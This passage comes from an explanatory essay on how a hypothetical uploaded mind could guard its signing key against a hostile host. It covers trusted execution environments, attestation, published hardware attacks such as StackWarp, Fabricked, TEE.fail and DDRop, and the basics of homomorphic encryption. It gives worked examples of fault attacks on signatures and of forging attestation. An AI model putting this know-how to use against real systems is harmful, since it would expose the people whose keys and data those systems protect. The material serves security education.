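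It isn't clear how far this carries over to an emulated brain. The tools for language models convert internal activity into the words the model is closest to producing, and a brain has no built-in vocabulary they could use. The host also can't write the first half of Ada's sentence for her without working out how to change the state of her brain. Cywiński and colleagues put their secrets in with a single round of training, and they warn that secrets a network acquires more naturally may be more spread out. That could apply to Ada, whose memories come from a whole human life.

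A key also contains much more information than a word or a gender. If the host could read each of the key's 78 digits with 95% accuracy, it would get the whole number right less than 2% of the time. But it wouldn't need a perfect reading, because it can check any guess against Ada's public key. If four of the digits are wrong, there are about 9.4 billion ways to correct them, and a single processor running ten thousand tests a second could try them all in 11 days. The host could also repeat the reading from the same snapshot and average out some of the errors.

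All of that assumes the host wants to learn the number while Ada keeps it to herself. The host could more easily start a copy of her, show the copy a contract she would be glad to sign, and wait for the copy to give the digits to the signing program.

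## How does trusted hardware shut the host out?

Chip makers try to make premise 2 false by preventing the host from reading everything in the machine. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory secret from the rest of the machine and its administrator. Ada's signing program could run there unscrambled and use her 7 in plaintext. A host that copied the machine's memory would get only ciphertext.

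### Locking the memory

AMD's design, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. Its engineers assumed that whoever runs the virtualisation layer is hostile, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*. The chip contains a second, much smaller processor with its own firmware, and the main processor can't read what the smaller one holds. When the host starts a protected virtual machine, the small processor picks a random AES key for it and loads the key, which never leaves the chip, into the circuit that connects the chip to the memory. That circuit encrypts everything on its way out and decrypts it on its way back.

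Most of the host's usual methods then fail. If it copies the memory from outside, or freezes the memory chips and carries them off, it gets only ciphertext. If it pauses Ada to read her registers, which is how a virtualisation layer defeats TRESOR, the processor encrypts them before handing over control. The chip also stops plugged-in devices from reaching her private memory. Newer chips can give her a clock that the host cannot alter. They can also hide the ciphertext from the host, which helps because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, and a host that watched for repeats could learn something about the data.

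Encryption alone would still let the host tamper with memory. The host chooses which piece of physical memory each of Ada's addresses refers to, so it could swap one piece for another without decrypting either. To prevent this, the chip keeps a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and at what address it belongs. If the host moves one of Ada's addresses to a different page, the chip raises an error because her operating system never accepted that page. Her operating system should then shut down. While the machine runs, a read returns either what Ada last wrote or an error, but the table doesn't stop the host from restarting her from an old saved file.

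### Proving what is running

A host could run Ada on an ordinary server and claim it was a TEE. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running, is meant to expose this lie.

As the host loads the starting program, the small processor hashes each page together with its address and the previous hash. The final hash is the program's measurement. Changing one byte, or loading two pages in a different order, produces a different measurement. Once running, the program can request a report of about a kilobyte from the chip. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, settings and any 64 bytes the program supplies. The chip signs the report with a key derived from secrets fused into the silicon at the factory. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a real AMD chip.

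### Moving Ada in

Suppose Ada lives on a computer she trusts and wants to move to a cheaper host. She encrypts her whole state with a storage key, gives the key to Ben, and sends the encrypted file to the new host. The move then goes like this:

1. Ben chooses a loader, which contains an operating system and the emulation software but no mind. He works out what its measurement should be.
2. The host starts the loader in a TEE. The loader generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key inside.
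3. Ben sends a random number that he has never used before. The loader asks the chip for a report, and fills the 64 free bytes with a hash of Ben's number and the temporary public key.
4. Ben checks the chip's certificate against a copy of AMD's root key that he already had. He then checks the report's signature, the measurement, the firmware version, the hash, and that debugging is off, since a debugger could read Ada's memory.
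5. Ben encrypts the storage key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the loader can decrypt it. The loader decrypts Ada's file, checks that nobody has altered it, and starts her.
6. Ada generates a new signing key inside the TEE. A second report, with a hash of the new public key in it, lets Ben register that key as hers.

Ben's random number stops the host from replaying an old report. The hash of the public key stops a less obvious fraud, in which the host runs a real TEE but gives Ben the host's own public key, so that the host can decrypt the storage key he sends.

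The host loads the starting program and can read it, so Ada can't be part of it. Her file has to arrive separately, and the key comes last. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for AI agents: each owner starts a public program, checks its attestation, and only then sends the secrets. Companies can automate Ben's job. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a "key broker", a service that releases the decryption key for an AI model once the machine has passed attestation.

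AMD also lets an owner sign the expected measurement in advance, and the chip then won't finish launching anything that doesn't match. But a hostile host can skip this optional step, so Ben still has to check the measurement.

Ada still depends on Ben after the move. The chip's memory key is temporary, so anything that must survive a restart needs a longer-lived storage key, according to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. Each time the machine restarts, someone has to check it and release the storage key. If Ben loses that key, Ada won't wake up after a restart. He could also betray her by using the key and a copy of the file to decrypt her on his own computer. She might do better to split the key among several friends.

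### Why Ada can't check for herself

An ordinary customer checks attestation from a phone or laptop that the host doesn't control, but Ada has to check from inside the machine she is running on. If she runs the check when she wakes up on the new machine, it passes whether she is in a real TEE or on an ordinary server with a hostile host. On the ordinary server, the host can alter the program that does the checking, the copy of AMD's root key it uses, or the words that appear in front of her.

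Ada learns nothing from the check, because she would see the same result either way. If she thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a fake, she should still think so afterwards. She also couldn't do the check in her head, because AMD's signatures use numbers of up to 116 digits. The check would also come too late, because by the time she is awake to run it, her mind and any keys in it are already in the machine's memory in plaintext.

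So somebody else must check the machine before anyone decrypts Ada. If every copy of her was encrypted and Ben releases the key only to a machine that passes, nobody could have started her on an ordinary server, so she can take some comfort from being awake at all. Her confidence then depends on how careful Ben is and on whether anyone, such as the clinic that scanned her, kept an unencrypted copy. She should settle both questions before she moves. A host with an unencrypted copy might even edit her memory of settling them, though it would need to understand her brain much better than it must to run it.

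### Which designs could hold a mind

In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed TEEs for AI agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and keep memories over many steps. They found no single best design, because each protects a different part of the machine.

| Design | What it protects | Could it hold Ada? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program | No, because protected memory is limited, but it could hold her signing program |
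| Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Only if she ran without GPUs, since they don't protect GPU memory on their own |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | Perhaps, as it has no built-in memory limit, but nobody sold the hardware as of April 2026 |
| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | GPU memory and the links between GPUs, with TDX or SEV-SNP protecting the main processor | The best candidate, with many machines working together |

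Ada's mind has to be inside the TEE along with her signing program. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), Turnkey, a company that manages keys for software agents, keeps the key in a TEE, and the agent can only request signatures. A similar setup with Ada's mind outside the TEE would stop the host from reading her key but not from using it, because whatever she used to identify herself to the TEE would be in memory that the host can read.

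*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the memory of a human cortex at roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or a petabyte. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs has about 1.5 terabytes of usable GPU memory, so Ada would need nearly 700 such servers. NVIDIA describes its newer Rubin system as the first TEE to cover a whole rack, and lists 75 terabytes of fast memory per rack. Ada would fit in about 14 of these racks if she could use all of their memory.

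The processing might need far more hardware than the memory does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would take a cluster about as capable as Colossus, the giant data centre of the AI company xAI. Ada would then be spread over many TEEs. Ben could check every machine himself, or check one and rely on it to check the others. The second plan would need rules for how trust passes from one machine to the next, and Forough and colleagues found no TEE design with such rules built in.

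### The cost in speed

Nobody has run a human emulation in a TEE, so the nearest measurements of the slowdown come from language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on B200s with protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software, but could reduce it by 30–40% with standard software.

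Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells this kind of computing, but they also traced where the time goes. The GPUs calculate as fast with protection as without it, but communication slows down because each command from the main processor to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, one at a time, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, protection made the step only 4% longer.

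Other measurements show larger slowdowns. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that a single H100, an older GPU, handled 11–21% more work without protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of only 4–8% on the H100, shrinking as the machine handles more text at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on its successor, the H200. Differences in software and workload probably explain much of the spread.

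Encryption might slow an emulated brain more than a language model answering questions, because neurons on different GPUs would have to exchange signals constantly. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18% and made small messages take about four times as long. Training a language model, which involves a lot of this traffic, lost 10–13% of its speed. They didn't measure traffic between separate servers, which Ada would also need. Still, if she lost 13% of her speed and would otherwise run in real time, she would experience about ten and a half months each calendar year.

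### An agent that changed its own passwords

The closest working case to Ada's is TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own account on X (formerly Twitter). The AI company Nous Research described it in *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024). The team, which included people from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, wanted to prove that no human was writing the agent's posts. Promising to forget the account's password would not have proved this, because people can't forget things on purpose and nobody could have verified the promise.

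The program generated the agent's Ethereum private key inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and never sent it out. Securing the Twitter account was harder because people knew its original password. The team gave the program the login for an email account with no recovery options, and the program replaced the password with one it generated inside the virtual machine. It then changed the Twitter password the same way, linked the account to that email address, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions. After that, the program posted every 30 minutes.

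Immediately after the password change, the program requested an attestation that included the account's name. The team published the source code so outsiders could read it, build the program themselves and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. A match meant the program they had read was the one that took over the account. The virtual machine had no administrator login, and the team could do nothing to it except stop it.

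The agent still depended on people in several ways. The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the TEE, through a service called OpenRouter, which the team had to trust to return the model's real answers. Whoever ran the model could have read what the agent sent it and changed what the agent said. The program was also set to print its credentials to a log after seven days so that the administrator could recover the account, which meant the agent had sole control of it for only a week. The team could unplug the machine at any time, and Twitter could still suspend the account.

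TEE_HEE is good evidence that a program can hold keys its own makers can't read, so long as the hardware works. It is weaker evidence that trusted hardware can protect a mind, because the part most like a mind ran on someone else's computer. Newer systems run more of the agent inside the trusted hardware. Forough and colleagues single out Omega, which combines SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and checks the agent's tool requests against a policy before they go out. They judge several kinds of trusted hardware ready for specific uses, but found no established system that provides end-to-end protection for an agent. The evidence is strongest for models answering single requests and much weaker for agents that keep memories for months, let alone for a lifetime, as Ada does.

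### What Ada still has to trust

With a TEE, Ada no longer needs to trust the host's administrators or their software, but she has to trust the chip maker a great deal. AMD could have built a back door into the processor. Anyone who obtained AMD's root key could certify a fake chip. An ordinary computer could then produce a report that passed all of Ben's checks, and Ben would send that computer the storage key. Firmware flaws can also make such forgery possible. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead note that researchers have already used such flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys of early SEV-SNP chips.

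She also has to trust the loader. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is secure, so a loader with a bug that leaks the storage key would still get a valid report. Someone has to read the source code and build it in a way that gives the same bytes every time, or the measurement won't match. Less code makes this easier. Abdollahi and colleagues put the trusted program that guards Arm's realms at about 27,000 lines, compared with about 300,000 for the virtualisation layer it shuts out. Ada's own operating system and emulator would add many more.

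Even when an upload runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the host can withhold processor time from her or switch her off. It can also see when she is active and how much data she sends.

For Ada, the hardest of SEV-SNP's assumptions is that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chip, for example by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. Asad and colleagues observe that in a data centre, the company that houses the machine typically also runs the virtualisation layer. Ada would be protected from that company's administrators but would still depend on its technicians not to tamper with the hardware. Although Flashbots took part in TEE_HEE, it considers current TEEs not secure enough for uses like this.

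## How well has trusted hardware held against its owner?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two designs most likely to protect the main processors that Ada would run on. Some attacks needed only software that the host already controls, and AMD has patched most of those. Others needed a few minutes of physical access to the hardware, and some of these worked on fully updated machines.

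### Attacks that need only software

An AMD processor core can run two programs at once on partly shared circuits, and the host chooses which programs run together. In January 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that a host could run its own code on the same core as a protected virtual machine and flip an undocumented setting to shift the machine's stack pointer, the number that records where a program's temporary data is. The host still couldn't read the encrypted memory, but the program inside the virtual machine used the wrong data and kept running.

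A single wrong calculation can reveal a key. In RSA, an older signature scheme than Ada's, the private key depends on two secret prime numbers whose product is public. Many programs save time by computing each signature in two halves, one for each prime, and combining them. Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, so the public number is 55, and the correct signature on some message is 17. The host has the program sign the same message again but disturbs only the half for 5, and the result is 39. Both signatures leave 6 when divided by 11, so their difference, 22, is a multiple of 11. The largest number that divides both 22 and 55 is 11, one of the secret primes.

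The same calculation is quick even with the primes of a 2,048-bit RSA key, which have more than 300 digits each. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on a protected machine 100 times and got a usable faulty signature 49 times. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second and none crashed the machine, so a host could try again after a failure.

Ada's Schnorr key isn't built from primes, so this calculation wouldn't find it. But Zhang and colleagues also used StackWarp to log in to a protected machine without its password, which worked in 7 of 10 attempts. In 16 of 20 attempts, they gave an ordinary user of such a machine administrator rights, and an administrator can read a key with a debugger, as on any other computer. Ada would be safer running without a login service, as Nous Research's agent does. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw's severity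 at only 3.2 out of 10 and lists patches from July 2025, six months before the attack became public.

The Fabricked attack, which became public in April 2026, let a host read a protected machine's memory outright. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips, joined by an interconnect that carries each read or write to its destination. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of the routes, and the host controls that firmware. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (*FABRICKED*) used that control to divert writes from the chip's small security processor while it was filling in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The set-up finished without an error, but the table still held whatever the host had put there.

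A host that controls the table can write to memory pages it shouldn't be able to change. One of these holds a virtual machine's settings, including whether debugging is on. The page is encrypted, but the host can replace the few bytes around that setting with arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to random bits. Each try has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, and the host can repeat it until it works. Over 1,006 runs, this took about two tries and 1.59 milliseconds on average. The chip would then decrypt any of the virtual machine's memory at the host's request.

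Ben's checks would not have caught this. He confirmed that debugging was off before he sent Ada's storage key, but the host could switch it on afterwards. Schlüter and colleagues could also forge the attestation by starting their own program and overwriting its measurement with a trusted program's, which worked every time. They tested only AMD's newest generation, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for that generation and two older ones, all released in November and December 2025. Ben can refuse a machine whose report shows it lacks the fix.

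Fabricked is unlikely to be the last attack of its kind. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde used the same interconnect to make the security processor write values the attacker chose. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the interconnect's settings span dozens of components, and nobody can exhaustively test how they interact.

### Extracting the secret behind the signatures

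AMD expected some of its firmware to have flaws, and designed the attestation keys to limit the damage. Each chip has a root seed, a 256-bit secret fused into it at the factory. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly to produce the signing key for its current firmware, using fewer hashes for newer versions. Someone who breaks version 3 can hash onwards to the key for version 2, but can't work back to the key for version 4, because reversing a hash is infeasible.

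None of this helps if an attacker gets the root seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it from Milan, the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, using only software. They reinstalled old firmware with a known flaw, which let them run their own code on the security processor. The chip stops that code from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them.

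A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Shen and Qin could therefore try to set one bit to 1, restart the machine, and check whether the signing key had changed. The key would change only if the bit had been a 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed, which lets an attacker sign a report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that the old flaw has been impossible to exploit on updated firmware since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the attack on the fuses, AMD replied that the attack needed no action because it depended on that flaw. But a host can reinstall the old firmware, and a Milan chip will run it. The faulty code is permanently in the chip, so Ben's best defence is to refuse Milan processors. Shen and Qin found that later generations have an extra check that blocks the attack's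 first step.

### Tapping the memory

Other attacks need physical access. The attacker either alters a memory module or fits an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built *DDRop* from $159 in parts. A technician can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack from a keyboard.

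| Attack | What the attacker does | What researchers obtained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Makes a memory module report twice its real size, so that two addresses lead to one place | Forged attestation on SEV-SNP | A check for double addresses at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Creates double addresses with an interposer after the start-up check has finished | Read and write access to memory that Intel SGX protects | Partial: Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, on newer processors |
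| WireTap (2025) | Records encrypted traffic to DDR4, an older type of memory | SGX attestation keys | None planned |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Records encrypted traffic to DDR5, the current type | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines | None planned |
| DDRop (2026) | Deletes chosen writes to DDR5 memory | Plaintext memory and forged attestation on TDX | Partial: the integrity mode protects other people's memory but not attestation |

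WireTap and TEE.fail describe how an attacker can find a secret without breaking the encryption, by looking for repeated ciphertext. The encryption is deterministic, so when ciphertext repeats at the same address, the data has repeated too.

Suppose Ada's signing program handles her one-time number k one bit at a time and stores the current bit at a fixed address. Her k is 8, or 1000 in binary. On the wires, the host sees one ciphertext followed by three copies of a different one. It can't decrypt either, but it can tell that k is 1000 or 0111, which is 8 or 7. Ada's signature includes R = 3. Dividing 2⁸ by 23 leaves a remainder of 3, while dividing 2⁷ by 23 leaves 13, so k must be 8. The host can then use the rest of the signature to work out that her private key is 7.

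In Intel's description of WireTap, the attacker builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts for data that can take only a few values, then looks up the ciphertexts that pass along the wires. AMD's newer chips can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but TEE.fail got around that feature by capturing the ciphertext with an interposer on the wires.

Zhang and colleagues note that programmers can prevent such leaks in their own software. That is practical for a short signing program but would be much harder for an emulator that constantly updates the state of a whole brain. An attacker who could see when parts of that state repeated might learn something about what Ada was thinking.

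DDRop exploits a different gap, the lack of a guarantee that data read from memory is the version last written (called freshness). Suppose Ada lowers her daily spending limit from 1,000 coins to 10, but the new value never reaches memory. The machine will later read 1,000, which decrypts correctly because it was once the real value. This rewinds one number instead of a whole mind. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops the host's software from swapping old pages in, but it can't help if a write never arrives.

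A memory module discards any command that arrives garbled and normally alerts the processor. DDRop garbles a chosen command and blocks the alert. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it against TDX while the processor was clearing a new page of its protected address tables. The page kept contents they had prepared, which gave them access to every address in the machine.

They then switched on debugging in someone else's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per try, as in Fabricked. They copied its memory and restored the original settings, so the virtual machine's owner would have noticed nothing. They also started their own program with the measurement of a trusted one.

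A host can sometimes serve stale data using software alone. An earlier attack, CacheWarp, did this on AMD processors until AMD fixed the flaw.

### Why designers accepted the gaps

A known method closes both gaps, but it has high overhead for large memories. The processor keeps a counter for every block of memory, raises it by one at each write, and uses it in both the encryption and a check value. The same data then encrypts differently each time, and old data fails the check.

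The counters take up far too much space to fit inside the processor. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and an 8-byte counter for each block adds up to 125 gigabytes. If the counters go in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore old counters along with the old data, so the counters need counters of their own. Each layer is an eighth of the size of the one below, and it takes six or seven more layers to reach one small enough to keep on the chip. In the worst case, the processor has to check every layer each time it reads a block.

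Intel's early SGX for personal computers varied the encryption at every write, which let it resist this kind of attack, as Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor*. Intel discontinued it, partly because of its poor performance. For servers, Intel and AMD chose encryption that works quickly on any amount of memory and has no counters. The trade-off between security and performance would be worse than usual for Ada, because she needs so much memory and would use much of it all the time.

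### One stolen key, many fake machines

An attack on a machine's memory harms whoever is using that machine, but a stolen attestation key can harm people who have never used the machine it came from, because someone checking a valid signature can't tell whether a chip or a thief made it. A host could buy one old server, take as long as it needs to extract the attestation key, and use the key to sign reports for ordinary computers with no protection.

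As with a stolen root key, those reports would pass all of Ben's checks, and he would send the storage key to a machine that the host can read. Patching Ada's intended machine wouldn't prevent this, because she would never reach it.

The problem extends to GPUs, which Ada would almost certainly need. TEE.fail used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any protection.

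Even a genuine report may not come from the machine Ben has in mind. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. Sakurai discusses two attacks on this combination that other researchers described in 2026. In a diversion, two machines run the same program with the same settings, so their reports match in everything Ben checks, and an attacker secretly redirects his connection from one to the other. In a relay, the attacker sits between Ben and a real TEE, reuses the TEE's evidence in its own connection to him, and reads everything that passes between them.

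Ben's procedure for moving Ada stops a relay unless a private key leaks, because the report contains a hash of the loader's public key. However, a hostile host could still divert Ada by starting the same loader on a machine in its own workshop, with an interposer already fitted, and all of Ben's checks would pass. Sakurai argues that a diversion is harmless if the second machine is as well guarded as the first, since both run a program that Ben trusts, but Ben's checks don't show whether the second machine is that well guarded.

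### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results, but say physical attacks fall outside their threat models, which define the attackers a product should resist. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and no protection against replayed data. It therefore didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation for TEE.fail.

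The policy has exceptions. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places another attack that needs physical access outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware against it.

The makers' position is consistent, and it suits many customers. A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company may worry mainly about hackers who take over the virtualisation layer, or an administrator who reads files out of curiosity, and leave the rest to the company's locks and staff checks. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that this technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Besides the provider's own staff, they list others who might get at a server, including anyone who handles it during delivery and police with legal powers to demand access.

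Ada's case is harder than the hospital's. A host that owns the machine can open it at any time without permission and has years to prepare. For such a host, premise 2 of the original argument, that the host can read everything in the machine, is nearly true again. TEE.fail and DDRop show that an attack costs a few hundred dollars and requires some expertise, which is very little compared with the property an upload might hold. The host must still attack trusted hardware deliberately and probably illegally, whereas on an ordinary server an administrator needs only a debugger.

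### Repairing the hardware

Firmware updates are the easiest remedy. They fixed StackWarp and Fabricked, and Ben can insist on them. But an update comes only after somebody has found and reported a flaw. AMD learned of Fabricked on 3 August 2025 and released its first fix on 26 November. Until then, a host that knew about the flaw could have used it even on a fully updated machine. If the host copied Ada's key before the update, she would still need a new one afterwards.

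Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud companies must hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix before the attack becomes public. But in this threat model, the cloud companies may be the attackers.

Updates can't change the circuit that encrypts memory. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode strengthens it somewhat, and Intel recommends the mode against attacks like Battering RAM that use double addresses. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the mode would have stopped them from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, because that machine and their own use different keys. They could still have forged the measurement of their own machine, because the mode detects data encrypted under the wrong key but accepts old data encrypted under the right one.

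Real memory freshness, which would prevent an attacker from replaying old data, would require new processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them. New processors would not stop every physical attack either. Shen and Qin describe an earlier attack in which researchers disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor at exactly the right moment to make it accept firmware without a valid signature. The researchers extracted attestation secrets from chips of the first three Zen generations without touching the memory.

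### Proving where the machine is

If the hardware can't keep its owner out, Ben can at least try to find out who could open it. An attestation report identifies the chip and the program running on it, but not the building where the chip is kept.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a TPM, a separate security module with a certificate from the cloud company. It links this evidence to the TEE's report, so that an attacker can't combine a TEE report from a workshop with a TPM certificate from a data centre. The implementation is for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. The method doesn't work on AMD's chips because they don't yet record enough about the running software.

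Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler and covers Intel, AMD and Arm. Every chip has a unique number, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate for it. The data centre's operator signs a certificate for the number of each chip there. Ben then compares the number on that certificate with the one in his evidence. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this added about five milliseconds to the usual check. Intel and AMD also offer ways to show who controls a machine, but each works only with its maker's chips.

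TEE Anchor would defeat the fake machines described earlier. The maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip number, so a key stolen from a server in a workshop works only with that server's number, which the data centre never signed. Diverting a server to the workshop would fail for the same reason. The operator has to cancel the certificate of any server it sells, or the buyer could pass the server off as still in the building.

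These proposals require Ada to trust the data centre's operator. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the operator's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the operator as a disinterested third party because they assume it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by carrying out a physical attack.

How well proof of location protects Ada depends on who her host is. Suppose a small firm runs her on servers rented from a large cloud company that has no particular interest in her. The firm controls her software, but only the cloud company can physically access the hardware. Proof of location then protects her well against the firm, provided that the two companies don't work together. If the cloud company is itself the host she fears, the proof shows only that the company has the machine.

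The argument from reputation is also weaker for Ada than for most customers. It relies on the operator expecting to be caught, but DDRop left its victim's attestation unchanged. It also relies on the gain being small, but an upload might own a great deal. A court order could make even an honest operator open the machine.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, tries to avoid relying on one company's word. Its members verify where machines are and add them to a shared register by majority vote. Their methods include visits in person and tags that reveal tampering. A tag might show Ada that somebody had opened her server, but by then the host could already have her key.

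## Can an upload run while it stays encrypted?

A patient host can open trusted hardware, so Ada might prefer a defence that still works when the host reads every byte in the machine. The main candidate is fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation on data without decrypting it. If it works, premise 1 is false, because a processor can compute a signature without having the private key in plaintext. Kun (2026) explains in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that running the computation reveals nothing about the inputs, the outputs or any value in between unless someone breaks the cryptography. In 1998, Sander and Tschudin could compute on encrypted data this way only for polynomials, and in 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that works for any program.

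### Adding bits without seeing them

Modern FHE is based on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. A toy version can be worked out on paper with all arithmetic modulo 64. Suppose Ada is still on her trusted home computer and wants to encrypt herself one bit at a time before she moves. Her secret decryption key is the pair (3, 5). She encodes the bit 0 as the number 0 and the bit 1 as 32, the number farthest from 0 modulo 64.

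To encrypt a 1:

1. She picks two random numbers, 10 and 7, and multiplies them by her secret: 3·10 + 5·7 = 65.
2. She adds 32 for the bit and a small random error, here 1, which makes 98.
3. She keeps the remainder, 34. The ciphertext is the pair (10, 7) together with 34.

To encrypt a 0, she picks 4 and 9, which give 3·4 + 5·9 = 57. She adds 0 for the bit and an error of 2, so the ciphertext is (4, 9) together with 59.

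The host can add the two encrypted bits without knowing either bit or the answer. It adds the ciphertexts number by number, which gives (14, 16) and 34 + 59 = 93, or 29 modulo 64. Anyone with the secret can decrypt this by computing 3·14 + 5·16 = 122, or 58 modulo 64, and subtracting 58 from 29. The result is −29, or 35 modulo 64. This is close to 32, so the answer is 1, which is correct because 1 + 0 = 1.

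The errors, which cryptographers call noise, protect the secret. Without them, every ciphertext of a known bit would be an exact equation in two unknowns, and the host could find the 3 and the 5 with school algebra. Noise puts each equation off by a small, unknown amount, and combining equations makes the errors worse. The host could still break this toy example by trying all 4,096 possible pairs. Kun gives a more realistic example with a secret of 800 numbers, each 0 or 1, and arithmetic modulo 2³². Nobody knows of a practical attack on LWE at the sizes people use. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Anthropic found a theoretical attack on some lattice-based encryption, the family that includes LWE, but it would need an impossibly large quantum computer.

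Noise also limits how much the host can compute. The errors of 1 and 2 became an error of 3 in the sum. Decryption works as long as the total stays below 16, the halfway point between 0 and 32. Beyond that, a 0 can decrypt as a 1.

### Multiplication makes the noise explode

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explains multiplication with a simpler scheme in *Exploring Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. The secret key is a prime number, say 101. A ciphertext is a random multiple of 101, plus a small even number as noise, plus the bit being encrypted. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is even or odd.

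One encryption of 1 is 7·101 + 4 + 1 = 712, and another is 9·101 + 6 + 1 = 916. The host multiplies them and gets 652,192. The owner divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the owner reads 1, the correct answer. But the remainders have grown from 5 and 7 to 35. If the host multiplies by 712 again, the remainder should be 35·5 = 175, but 175 is more than 101, so it wraps around to 74. Because 74 is even, the owner reads 0 instead of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

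In LWE schemes, decrypting one ciphertext uses the secret numbers 3 and 5, but decrypting the product of two ciphertexts also uses 3·3, 3·5 and 5·5, so each multiplication would make the ciphertexts longer. To prevent this, the owner gives the host encrypted copies of 3·3, 3·5 and 5·5, which the host uses to shrink each result back to the normal length.

Kun describes a program he worked on that had room for 29 bits of noise and started with about 12. Each addition added one bit of noise, and each multiplication doubled the number of bits, so the program could do one multiplication and about five additions before noise corrupted its data. An emulated brain would reach that limit almost immediately.

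### Bootstrapping

Decrypting removes the noise because the last step rounds the result to 0 or 32, but Ada can't let the host decrypt anything. Gentry's idea, called bootstrapping, was to have the host carry out the decryption under encryption.

1. Before she moves, Ada encrypts every bit of her decryption key and gives the result to the host.
2. When a ciphertext gets too noisy, the host runs the decryption procedure on it, using the encrypted key in place of the real one.
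3. The procedure subtracts and rounds as usual, which removes the old noise. Because the key was encrypted, the answer comes out encrypted too.
4. The host now has a fresh ciphertext of the same bit. Its only noise comes from running the procedure, and that amount is the same every time.

The host can repeat this indefinitely, so the computation never has to stop. But the decryption procedure must be simple enough to finish before its own noise ruins the answer. Buterin's simple scheme doesn't meet this requirement, and Gentry needed difficult tricks to get around the problem. Later schemes based on LWE made the requirement easier to meet.

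Ada can encrypt the decryption key under a second key, or under itself. Using the same key is more convenient but requires an extra assumption, known as circular security, that encrypting a key under itself reveals nothing. Such a scheme is harder to prove secure, though Buterin notes that many cryptographers see no significant risk in practice.

### From two operations to a whole mind

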